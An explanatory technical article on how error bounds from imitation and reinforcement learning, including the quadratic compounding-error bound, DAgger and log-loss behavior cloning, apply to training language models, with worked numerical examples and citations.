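# How far error bounds for imitation and reinforcement learning apply to language models

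## What do imitation and reinforcement learning mean for a model that writes text?

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers developed much of the theory of both with robots, vehicles and games in mind. A good part of this theory consists of error bounds, which are proven limits on how much worse than the expert a learner can do with a given amount of training data. In the best-known bound for imitation, the allowed error grows with the square of the number of decisions.

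Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn by both imitation and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, they learn to imitate a huge body of text. Post-training, which turns the resulting model into a usable assistant, combines more imitation with reinforcement learning. For the error bounds to apply, writing text must first fit the theory's definitions, and it fits them unusually well.

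### One answer as a series of decisions

Suppose a user types, "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. How many minutes does the trip take?" The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The number of tokens in the reply is the horizon, H. A reply that includes the working might have 60 tokens, while a long mathematical argument might have tens of thousands.

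Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat text generation as a formal decision problem. The state at each step is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text plus that token. Appending "85" to a given text always produces the same longer text, whereas a robot that repeats a movement may end up somewhere different because a wheel slipped. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness therefore comes from the model's own sampling.

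A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state, which is exactly what a language model does with the tokens of its vocabulary. One complete run, prompt and full reply together, is a trajectory. A reward function $r_h$ assigns a number to the token chosen at step $h$, given the text before it. The sum of these numbers is the return, and the expected return of a policy π averages it over prompts and over the model's random choices:

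$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_H\right]$$

Regret is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. If a correct answer earns one point, and the expert gets questions like the train question right 90% of the time and the learner 80%, the regret is 0.1. Regret is negative when the learner does better than the expert. The definition doesn't require a good expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that their expert can be any policy, not only an optimal one, so a careless learner can have small regret if the expert is careless too.

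The bounds depend heavily on how large the return can get. Foster and colleagues assume that the rewards in one episode always add up to something between 0 and a number R. Under sparse reward, such as one point for a final answer of 85 and nothing otherwise, R stays the same however long the reply is. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses a sparse reward that is zero at every token except the last, which receives between 0 and 1. Under dense reward, each token can receive up to one point, for example for being free of mistakes, so R can be as large as H. A regret of 2 is trivial for a reply of 1,000 tokens if R is 1,000, but it cannot occur if R is 1. Only the range of the total matters, so a reward that gives 1/H for each good token still has R = 1, even though it arrives at every step.

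### Next-token training as behavior cloning

Behavior cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning: collect trajectories from the expert, then fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. For text this amounts to fitting whole replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(a_{1:H}\mid x)=\pi_1(a_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_2(a_2\mid x,a_1)\cdots\pi_H(a_H\mid x,a_1,\ldots,a_{H-1})$$

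Here $x$ is the prompt, $a_h$ the token at step $h$ and $a_{1:H}$ the whole reply. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log\pi(a_{1:H}\mid x)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}-\log\pi_h(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})$$

Each term on the right is the log loss on one token, the usual training objective of a language model. If the model gives the three tokens of an expert's reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it gives the whole reply a probability of 0.36. The three losses, in natural logarithms, are about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, and they add up to 1.02, which is −log 0.36. Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as raising the likelihood of the expert's complete replies. Foster and colleagues use this identity to apply standard statistical results on maximum likelihood when some policy the learner can represent equals the expert (the realizability assumption).

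Every factor in the product conditions on text the expert wrote. During training, the model predicts token 40 after 39 of the expert's tokens, but in use it does so after 39 of its own.

### Who the expert is

The expert changes from one stage of training to the next. In pre-training, it is whatever process produced the text. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a pre-trained model learns to mimic a group of people with different abilities and biases. They write the expert as a mixture of these people, each weighted by how likely that person was to be writing in the given context. For the train question, the expert is roughly everybody who has written down an answer to something similar, including those who got it wrong, so low regret against this expert is only weak evidence that the model answers well.

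In supervised fine-tuning, the expert is whoever wrote the curated prompts and replies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that this closely resembles behavior cloning and depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. In distillation, the expert is another model, called the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, describes several smaller models that learned from the large one this way.

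Unlike human writers, a teacher model can supply its probability for every possible next token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that full distillation matches the student's distribution to the teacher's across the whole vocabulary, while ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies replaces each teacher distribution with one token sampled from it. Developers also sample replies from a model, keep the successful ones and fine-tune on those. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that the expert in that case is the original model conditioned on success.

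### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. Its objective is the expected reward of replies that the model itself writes. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, for text. Leaving out a normalization for length, the direction in which it moves the model's weights θ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a_{1:H}\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,a_{1:H})\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})\right]$$

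where $r(x,a_{1:H})$ is the reward for the complete reply. The gradient for imitation looks almost the same. It has a constant 1 in place of the reward, and the average runs over the expert's replies. Both methods push up the log-probability of tokens, imitation for everything the expert wrote and reinforcement learning for what the model wrote, in proportion to the score.

Many current algorithms also subtract a baseline from the reward, so that below-average replies lose probability. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 replies to the train question end in 85, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reply gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weight applies to the whole reply, including a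 clumsy sentence in a correct reply, which gains probability, and a sound subtraction in a wrong reply, which loses probability.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its model, with 16 replies per question and without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Simple rules checked the final answer and the format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average score of human competitors.

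### How the two methods differ

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by who produced the training text. Off-policy methods use text from outside, while on-policy methods use the current model's own output. Suppose the model starts its reply with "From 9:40 to 11:05 is over two hours." A competent expert never writes this, so behavior cloning supplies no example of how to continue. Under reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from that prefix each time it makes the mistake, and a reply that corrects itself and reaches the right answer of 85 minutes is rewarded. The DeepSeek paper describes a sudden increase in the word "wait" in R1-Zero's reasoning during training, as one would expect if self-correction increased reward.

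Imitation and reinforcement learning also give the model different feedback. Imitation supplies a target at every position but no reward, so it doesn't distinguish a slip that ruins the answer from a harmless synonym. Reinforcement learning usually supplies a single number for the whole reply, but that number measures what the developer is trying to improve, or at least a proxy for it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, calls the signal dense in fine-tuning and sparse in reinforcement learning. The post uses these terms for how often feedback arrives, whereas theorists use them for the range of the total reward. Fine-tuning gives feedback on every token even when the reward later used to judge the model is a single point for the final answer.

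The states a model trains on can be chosen separately from the signal it learns from. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) describes this method as now a standard part of post-training and credits it with reducing exposure bias, the mismatch between training on the expert's prefixes and generating from the student's own.

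Although the DeepSeek paper argues that imitation caps a model at the level of its human examples, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can surpass its experts when it imitates a crowd of them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on made-up facts from 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and each wrong in different ways. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but only when it always chose its most probable token, which works like a majority vote. When it drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as an exact copy would, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The gain therefore came from the decoding rule, since an exact copy of the crowd would have zero regret relative to it but would be no more accurate.

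However, if people write mostly about what they know, the crowd can outperform each of its members, and so can a model that imitates it. A further experiment used questions that need facts from two different experts. These questions lie outside the training distribution, so a bound on average error under that distribution doesn't guarantee accuracy on them.

Reinforcement learning has no expert in its objective, so it has no ceiling of this kind, but the starting model must already give the right answer a reasonable probability. If all 16 replies to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from them.

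### Three distances between distributions

Regret compares two averages, but the proofs mostly compare the expert's and the learner's whole distributions over replies. Three measures of distance between these distributions recur in the proofs. In the simplest example, a reply is either right or wrong, and the expert is right with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.8.

| Distance | Calculation | Value |
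|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ (0.1 + 0.1) | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√0.9 − √0.8)² + (√0.1 − √0.2)² | 0.020 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the expert | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) | 0.037 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the learner | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) | 0.044 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. Squared Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 2 and lies between the square of the total variation and twice the total variation. It matters because maximum likelihood training provably makes it small under realizability.

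KL divergence is the average log ratio of the expert's and the learner's probabilities. Next-token training minimizes the KL divergence averaged over the expert, which Wang and colleagues show differs from the expected log loss only by a term that does not depend on the model. Whether the average is over the expert or the learner matters most when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the expert were never wrong and the learner were wrong 20% of the time, the KL divergence averaged over the expert would be 0.22. Averaged over the learner, it would be infinite, because the learner gives some probability to something the expert never does.

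Rohatgi and colleagues, following Foster and colleagues, state that if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest regret over all reward functions is exactly the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories. The reward function that produces this regret gives 1 to replies that the expert writes more often than the learner does, and 0 to all others. In the example, it gives 1 to right answers, and the regret is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A bound on total variation therefore limits the regret under every way of grading replies on that scale.

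### Average error and a particular harmful act

This sounds like a safety guarantee, and in a weak sense it is one. Let A be a particular harmful act, for instance a reply that contains working instructions for making a nerve agent. It follows from the definition of total variation that

$$P_{\text{learner}}(A)\le P_{\text{expert}}(A)+\text{total variation}$$

Suppose the expert gives harmful instructions in one of every million replies, and the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's distributions of replies is 0.01. On any scale from 0 to 1, the learner's average score is then at most 0.01 below the expert's, a gap most developers would accept. The same bound allows the learner to give harmful instructions in slightly more than 1% of replies, about ten thousand times the expert's rate. A learner that gets the arithmetic wrong in an extra 1% of replies can have the same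 expected task error as one that gives harmful instructions in an extra 1%. If the harmful replies also contain the right answer, they don't lower the task score.

A guarantee of this form cannot put the model's rate of A below the expert's. If the expert does A in one of every thousand replies, a perfect copy does too, and its regret is zero. Reinforcement learning may have no expert to put into the inequality, and a reward that checks only the final answer carries no information about A. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with replies that annotators had marked safe or unsafe, and used it in the last stage of training R1.

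## Where does the quadratic error bound come from?

A cloned policy is trained on states the expert reached, but it has to act in the states its own actions lead to. Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network in the 1980s to steer by imitating a human driver, had already noted that the network needed examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of good driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this mismatch between training and acting can make regret grow with the square of the number of steps.

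### The derivation

Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state, and every step earns between 0 and 1 point. Let $\epsilon_h$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert at step $h$ when the state comes from one of the expert's trajectories. The average of $\epsilon_h$ over the $H$ steps is $\epsilon$, the error rate a developer would measure on held-out demonstrations.

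Now the learner acts on its own. Until its first error it does exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets only states that the expert meets. The probability that the first error falls at step $h$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_h$. After that error the proof assumes the worst, namely that the learner earns nothing from step $h$ to the end, while the expert would have earned a full point at each of the $H-h+1$ steps that remain. Adding up over all the steps gives

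$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\epsilon_h\,(H-h+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\epsilon_h\;=\;\epsilon H^2$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the learner. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is εH(H+1)/2, about half the final bound. Regret also cannot exceed H, the most there is to lose.

Because ε is measured only on the expert's states, it gives no information about how the learner behaves anywhere else. The proof therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the learner does badly after its first error.

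### What the quadratic needs

Suppose a learner errs independently with probability ε = 0.001 at each of H = 100 steps. The probability of no error through step $h$ is then $0.999^h$. If the learner never recovers, it loses a point at every step from the first error onward, so its expected loss is the sum of $1-0.999^h$ over the 100 steps, or about 4.9 points out of 100. If it recovers after one step, each error loses one point and the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the only point is for the final answer and any error loses it, the learner fails with probability $1-0.999^{100}$, about 9.5%.

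| Steps | Expected loss: a point per step, no recovery | Expected loss: a point per step, recovery after one step | Chance of failure: one final point, any error fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | over 99.9% |

When the episode doubles from 100 to 200 steps, the loss without recovery almost quadruples, while the losses in the other two columns roughly double. Quadratic growth therefore requires both dense reward and no recovery. It also requires episodes that are short compared with the average time to the first error. In a 10,000-step episode, the learner almost certainly makes an error, usually early on, and loses about 90% of the reward. Beyond that length, the loss can only grow roughly in proportion to H.

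*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks with a single success-or-failure reward at the end and obtains a bound of order εH. Foster and colleagues write the general bound as RHε up to a constant, where R is the range of the total reward, so the bound is quadratic in H only when R grows with H.

### Three states are enough

Ross and Bagnell also showed that the bound is tight, using a three-state problem that Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) describe in full in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*. Every episode starts in $s_0$. The expert's action there leads to $s_1$, where the expert stays for the rest of the episode. The wrong action leads to $s_2$, where the learner then stays. An action has a loss of 0 if it is what the expert would do in that state, and 1 otherwise.

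Suppose a learner errs in $s_0$ with probability εH, never errs in $s_1$ and always errs in $s_2$. On the expert's trajectories it can err only at the first of the H steps, so its average error rate is εH/H = ε. When it acts on its own, it errs at the first step with probability εH and then loses a point at every step, so its expected regret is εH × H = εH². With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, it errs in 10% of episodes and loses an average of 10 points per episode. That is about twice the 4.9 points in the table, because all its errors on the expert's path happen at the first step, where an error loses the most reward.

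This example is about one particular learner, which a sensible training method might never produce. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that a single expert trajectory shows the right action in both $s_0$ and $s_1$, so a learner that copies them exactly has zero regret. Brantley and colleagues ran 500 trials of cloning on this problem, with episodes of up to 500 steps, and found high regret in some trials, although the average was good. They drew each cloned policy at random from those compatible with the demonstrations, so it could still give the wrong action in $s_0$ some probability. A language model that samples its tokens is closer to these policies than to the exact copier, because it gives every token at least a little probability.

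Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen that is closer still to text. A model predicts the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item and errs with probability ε. When it has to rely on its own previous item instead, the expected number of mistakes can be

$$\frac{H+1}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

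With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 when the model always sees the correct previous item. The same formula describes a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol should repeat the one before. One copying error makes every later symbol wrong until a second copying error restores the correct symbol.

### Where the second factor of H comes from

Experts who write text are not deterministic, so "error" needs a broader meaning. Let ε now be the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's next-token distributions, averaged over the expert's prefixes. Imagine writing two replies to the same prompt side by side, one from each distribution, and drawing each pair of tokens jointly so that they coincide as often as possible. They then differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance at that prefix. As long as the replies agree,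 they share a prefix that the expert wrote, and the chance that they ever part is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps. Since the total variation distance between two distributions is never larger than the probability that a jointly drawn pair differs,

$$\text{TV}\left(P_{\text{expert}},P_{\text{learner}}\right)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\text{TV}\left(\pi^\star_h,\hat\pi_h\right)\right]\;=\;H\epsilon$$

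Here the P's are distributions over whole replies, and the bound in the example is 0.1. The bound contains only one factor of H, whatever the reward. Recovering from a slip doesn't tighten the bound, because a reply with a corrected slip still differs from one without the slip.

Regret is at most R times this distance, which gives RHε. The second factor of H therefore comes from adding up reward, and it appears only if the total can reach H. If the total stays between 0 and 1, regret is at most Hε.

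Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same εH² bound for experts who choose actions at random, but they warn that it is a poor guide to how much data cloning needs. Estimating a distribution over A possible actions from N samples leaves a total variation error of order √(A/N) in the worst case, even in a single state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million samples after the same prefix could still leave an error of about 0.3. They analyze whole trajectories instead and show that a learner that copies the observed action frequencies does much better than this calculation implies.

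### DAgger

If the trouble is that nobody has shown the learner what to do in its own states, the obvious remedy is to ask. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this as follows:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert and fit a first policy to them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
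4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and fit a new policy to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The expert can take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. In experiments, the simple version without this often worked best. The experiments covered a racing game with a human expert, Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and handwriting recognition. DAgger did better than the earlier methods in both games.

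Suppose the model's answer to the train question again starts with the false claim that the trip takes over two hours. Under DAgger, the expert reads the model's answer instead of writing its own and, at each position, supplies the token it would have written next. After the false claim, that token might be "Wait".

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. In each round the learner commits to a policy, then incurs a loss on the states that policy produces. If the loss function is strongly convex, refitting to all the data so far brings the average loss over the rounds close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. The "no-regret" in the paper's title refers to this comparison, not to regret against the expert. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the policies has an error rate *on its own states* close to the best achievable on the collected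 data.

That best achievable rate may be well above the ε of behavior cloning, since one policy now has to fit the expert's choices both on and off the expert's path. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. They argue that this term is hard to evaluate, so a strong guarantee in the online-learning framework may not give an equally strong guarantee about how much data is needed.

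### What one wrong action costs

To get from an error rate to regret, one also has to know how much an error costs. Let $Q^\star_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later decision. The recoverability μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause under this arrangement:

$$\mu=\max_{h,s,a}\left[Q^\star_h(s,\pi^\star(s))-Q^\star_h(s,a)\right]_+$$

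The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. For the bound, let $J_h$ be the expected return when the learner takes the first $h$ actions and the expert takes the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's return, $J_H$ is the learner's, and regret is the sum of the drops in between:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(J_{h-1}-J_h\right)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\pi}\left[Q^\star_h(s,\pi^\star(s))-Q^\star_h(s,\hat\pi(s))\right]$$

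The returns $J_{h-1}$ and $J_h$ differ only in who acts at step $h$. The learner has taken all the earlier actions in both cases, so the state comes from the learner's own distribution. If learner and expert agree there, the term is zero, and if they disagree it is at most μ. Writing $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ for the average error rate on the learner's own states,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mu H\epsilon_{\text{own}}$$

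If H = 100 and the learner's error rate is 0.001 on the states it visits, it loses at most 0.1 points when μ is 1 and at most 10 when μ is 100. These bounds follow from an identity called the performance difference lemma, which is still a standard tool. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) starts from it to design a new interactive algorithm.

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes recoverability, μ, as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. If each mistake-free token earns one point and an expert who takes over needs ten tokens to correct an error, that error lowers the score by about ten points. When only the final answer counts, μ is the largest drop that one token can cause in the expert's chance of answering correctly.

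In the three-state example, μ is only 1, because an expert in $s_2$ would act correctly at once. The learner's regret is still quadratic because it doesn't know how to act there, which makes its error rate on its own states 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 measured on the expert's. The linear bound holds with this higher rate, since 1 × 100 × 0.1 gives the same 10 points as before. So part of the step from a quadratic to a linear bound is a change in what ε measures. In practice, DAgger has the advantage of training the learner directly to reduce its error rate on its own states. In this example, one answer about $s_2$ is enough to teach it the right action there.

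### The price of asking

DAgger requires an expert who can be asked about any state the learner reaches. This is impossible for pre-training text, because the people who wrote it can't be asked about the model's output. Paid annotators can serve as the expert instead, and so can a teacher model, which can be queried at any prefix, as in on-policy distillation.

Foster and colleagues state the bounds for cloning and DAgger in terms of the number of trajectories, n, and the number of policies the learner can choose from, |Π|. The classical bound for cloning is of order RH log|Π|/n and the one for DAgger is of order μH log|Π|/n, so asking the expert improves the bound by a factor of R/μ. This comparison uses the older analysis of cloning, which counts errors. Training with log loss changes the comparison considerably.

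Labeling every step of a long trajectory is wasteful, however. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the cost per labeled state and ask the expert about only one randomly chosen state from each run. If each answer costs C times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, their guarantee beats the best known one for cloning when C is well below R/μ. With R = 1,000 and μ = 10, an answer would have to cost well under 100 times as much as a demonstration step. On several simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Their theory assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can represent.

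Brantley and colleagues avoid querying the expert. They train several policies on the same demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to penalize the learner for entering states where those policies disagree. They assume that disagreement indicates unfamiliar states. Their regret bound is linear in H, with a problem-dependent coefficient that is at most about 12 in the three-state example. The learner still needs to be able to try actions in its environment.

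### When interaction cannot help

Rajaraman and colleagues asked in 2020 whether any algorithm could avoid the quadratic dependence on H. They studied the simplest setting, with |S| states, where the learner must learn the expert's action separately for each state at each step. Given N expert trajectories, the expert has a probability of order |S|/N of visiting a state at step $h$ that no recorded trajectory visited at that step. A cloned policy copies the expert wherever there is data, so it errs only in the unseen states. Substituting |S|/N for ε in the classical bound gives a regret of order |S|H²/N.

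They then constructed a problem in which no learner can do better, apart from constant factors. Its states include one common state, a set of rare ones and a dead end. The expert's action always sends the learner to a fresh random state, while every other action sends it to the dead end, where it earns no reward for the rest of the episode. Each rare state comes up with probability 1/(N+1), so any given one has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N trajectories at a particular step. If the learner meets a state that is absent from the data at that step, it has to guess. By step $h$ it has guessed wrong with probability of order |S|h/N, and summing the lost reward over H steps gives the H². With 100 states, 100,000 trajectories and 100 steps, |S|/N is 0.001 and |S|H²/N is 10, as in the earlier example.

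Access to the expert doesn't change this. A learner that departs from the expert's advice reaches the dead end and learns nothing more in that episode, so it learns the most by following the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound because one wrong action here loses all the remaining reward, so μ is close to H. Interaction reduces the dependence on the horizon when mistakes are reversible but the learner doesn't know how to reverse them.

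Knowing the dynamics, meaning where each action leads, does help the learner. It can then plan its way back from unfamiliar states without having seen the expert do so. The 2020 paper's algorithm copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the data. It uses the other half to estimate how often the expert visits each state after leaving the ones in the first half, and chooses its remaining actions to match those frequencies. Its regret is at most of order |S|H^{3/2}/N, or H√(|S|/N) if that is smaller. In the example with 100 states, the bound falls from 10 to 1, again up to constants. A year later, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues proved that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible in general when there are at least three states. For problems with three states where the expert is also optimal and the only reward comes at the end, they can remove the dependence on H, apart from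 logarithmic factors.

The dynamics are always known for a language model, but the model cannot return to the expert's path after leaving it, because a text that has diverged never becomes the same text again. It can recover only in the sense that it can still earn the reward. The bound |S|H²/N is also uninformative for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens. The bound therefore exceeds H, the maximum possible loss, for any dataset that could exist. The lower bound applies to learners that must learn the right action separately for each state and step, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every step and generalizes from one text to another.

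## Does training with log loss make the error independent of length?

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound starts from the learner's error rate on the expert's states. Language models train on log loss instead, and Foster and colleagues show that this choice can remove one factor of the sequence length H. They assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly (realizability) and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, if the expert is deterministic and the only reward is a single point for the final answer, the bound doesn't depend on length. If every token can earn a point, the bound grows in proportion to H. The guarantee is weaker when the expert chooses at random, as the sources of most text do.

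### From likelihood to distance

Let Π be the set of candidate policies, assumed finite for now. Log-loss cloning picks the policy that gives the n recorded trajectories the highest joint probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation with whole trajectories as the data points. In robotics, the probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but that factor is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice.

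Maximum likelihood rarely picks a policy far from the expert. Take one wrong policy π, and let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between its distribution over trajectories and the expert's. For a trajectory τ drawn from the expert, the square root of the likelihood ratio has the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\left[\sqrt{\frac{P^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{\text{expert}}(\tau)}}\right]=1-\frac{D^2}{2}$$

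The trajectories are independent, so the same quantity for the whole dataset averages $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. The wrong policy can beat the expert only if its likelihood ratio is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. The probability that any of the policies at distance D² or more wins is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-nD^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for D² gives the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

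$$D^2\left(P_{\text{learner}},P_{\text{expert}}\right)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0037. H doesn't appear in it because each trajectory counts as one data point, regardless of its length.

Longer replies can be no harder to copy, even though they give the learner more chances to err. Suppose that the expert writes strings of H random zeros and ones, that each symbol is a one with the same unknown probability, and that the learner estimates this probability from n strings. The learner has nH symbols to learn from, so the expected squared Hellinger distance is about 1/(4nH) per symbol, or about 1/(4n) over a whole string. The length cancels because longer strings also provide more data about the one probability the learner needs. If every position has its own unknown probability, the learner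 has only n symbols from which to estimate each one, and the total is about H/(4n).

### The proof for a deterministic expert

Regret is at most R times the total variation distance, which can be as large as the square root of D². In the example with a million policies, that only guarantees a regret below 0.061 when R is 1. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove a much better bound:

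$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;4R\cdot D^2\left(P_{\text{learner}},P_{\text{expert}}\right)$$

In the example, this is 0.015. It also improves faster with data, because ten times as many trajectories reduce D² to a tenth but its square root only to about a third.

The proof measures disagreement over whole trajectories. Suppose a policy π runs for one episode, and at every state it visits we record the action a second policy π′ would take. Let ρ(π‖π′) be the probability that at least one of these actions differs from the one π took. The proof has three steps.

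1. Regret is at most R times ρ(expert‖learner). Episodes in which the learner would have agreed with the expert at every step add no more to the expert's return than to the learner's. The expert can gain an advantage only in the other episodes, and in each of those it gains at most R.

2. The measure is symmetric, so ρ(expert‖learner) equals ρ(learner‖expert). The probability of complete agreement is a sum over all trajectories, in which each trajectory contributes

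$$P_{\text{env}}(\tau)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi^\star_h(a_h\mid s_h)\,\hat\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)$$

where $P_{\text{env}}(\tau)$ is the environment's part of the probability. Swapping the two policies leaves this product unchanged. As long as they agree, they take the same actions and pass through the same states, so it makes no difference which of them is in control.

3. ρ(learner‖expert) is at most 4D². The squared Hellinger distance adds up $(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$ over all trajectories, where p is the learner's probability and q the expert's. A deterministic expert never produces a trajectory that departs from its own choices, so for such a trajectory q is zero and the contribution is simply p. Together, these contributions make up the learner's probability of ever departing from the expert, which is ρ(learner‖expert). This direct calculation shows that ρ is at most D² itself. The published proof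 takes another route and loses a factor of 4, which is why the theorem has a 4 in it.

Ross and Bagnell's argument also needs the probability that the learner leaves the expert's path. It bounds this probability by adding up H error rates, and since only their average ε is known, the sum can reach Hε. Maximum likelihood limits the probability of any departure directly, without a sum over steps. The symmetry then makes it possible to move from the learner's trajectories to the expert's without loosening the bound, whereas this mismatch introduces a factor of H in the older argument.

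Like the older proof, the new one assumes that the learner could lose the entire reward after a departure. It guarantees only that departures are rare. With H = 100 and one point per step, the bound in the example is 1.5 points out of 100. The older bound, of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/n, would be about 18 points times a constant.

### Why counting errors falls short

The older analysis of cloning uses indicator loss, which is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, averaged over steps. It first bounds the error rate ε on the expert's states by a term of order log|Π|/n, then bounds regret by RHε. Foster and colleagues point out that neither inequality can be improved in general. However, the worst case for the first inequality involves a different learner from the worst case for the second.

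Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, each step can earn a point, and the learner's error rate is 0.001. The learner could reach this rate by erring at every step of one episode in a thousand, perhaps because those episodes start from an unusual state. There is a 37% chance that no demonstration starts there, so a learner could easily end up like this, but it would lose at most 100 points in 0.1% of episodes, an average of at most 0.1. A learner could also reach this rate by erring only at the first step, in 10% of episodes, as in the three-state problem. It would then lose 10 points on average, but about 100 of the 1,000 demonstrations would contradict this policy, so a learner that fits the data well would reject it. Both learners have the same average error rate, so an analysis based on that rate has to allow for the worse one.

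Indicator loss also achieves the better rate, with regret of order R log|Π|/n, when all the candidate policies are deterministic and the learner matches every recorded action. Log loss has the advantage when training stops short of the best fit. If the indicator loss ends up $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ above its minimum, regret can be as large as $RH\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, whereas with log loss the extra regret is only of order $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

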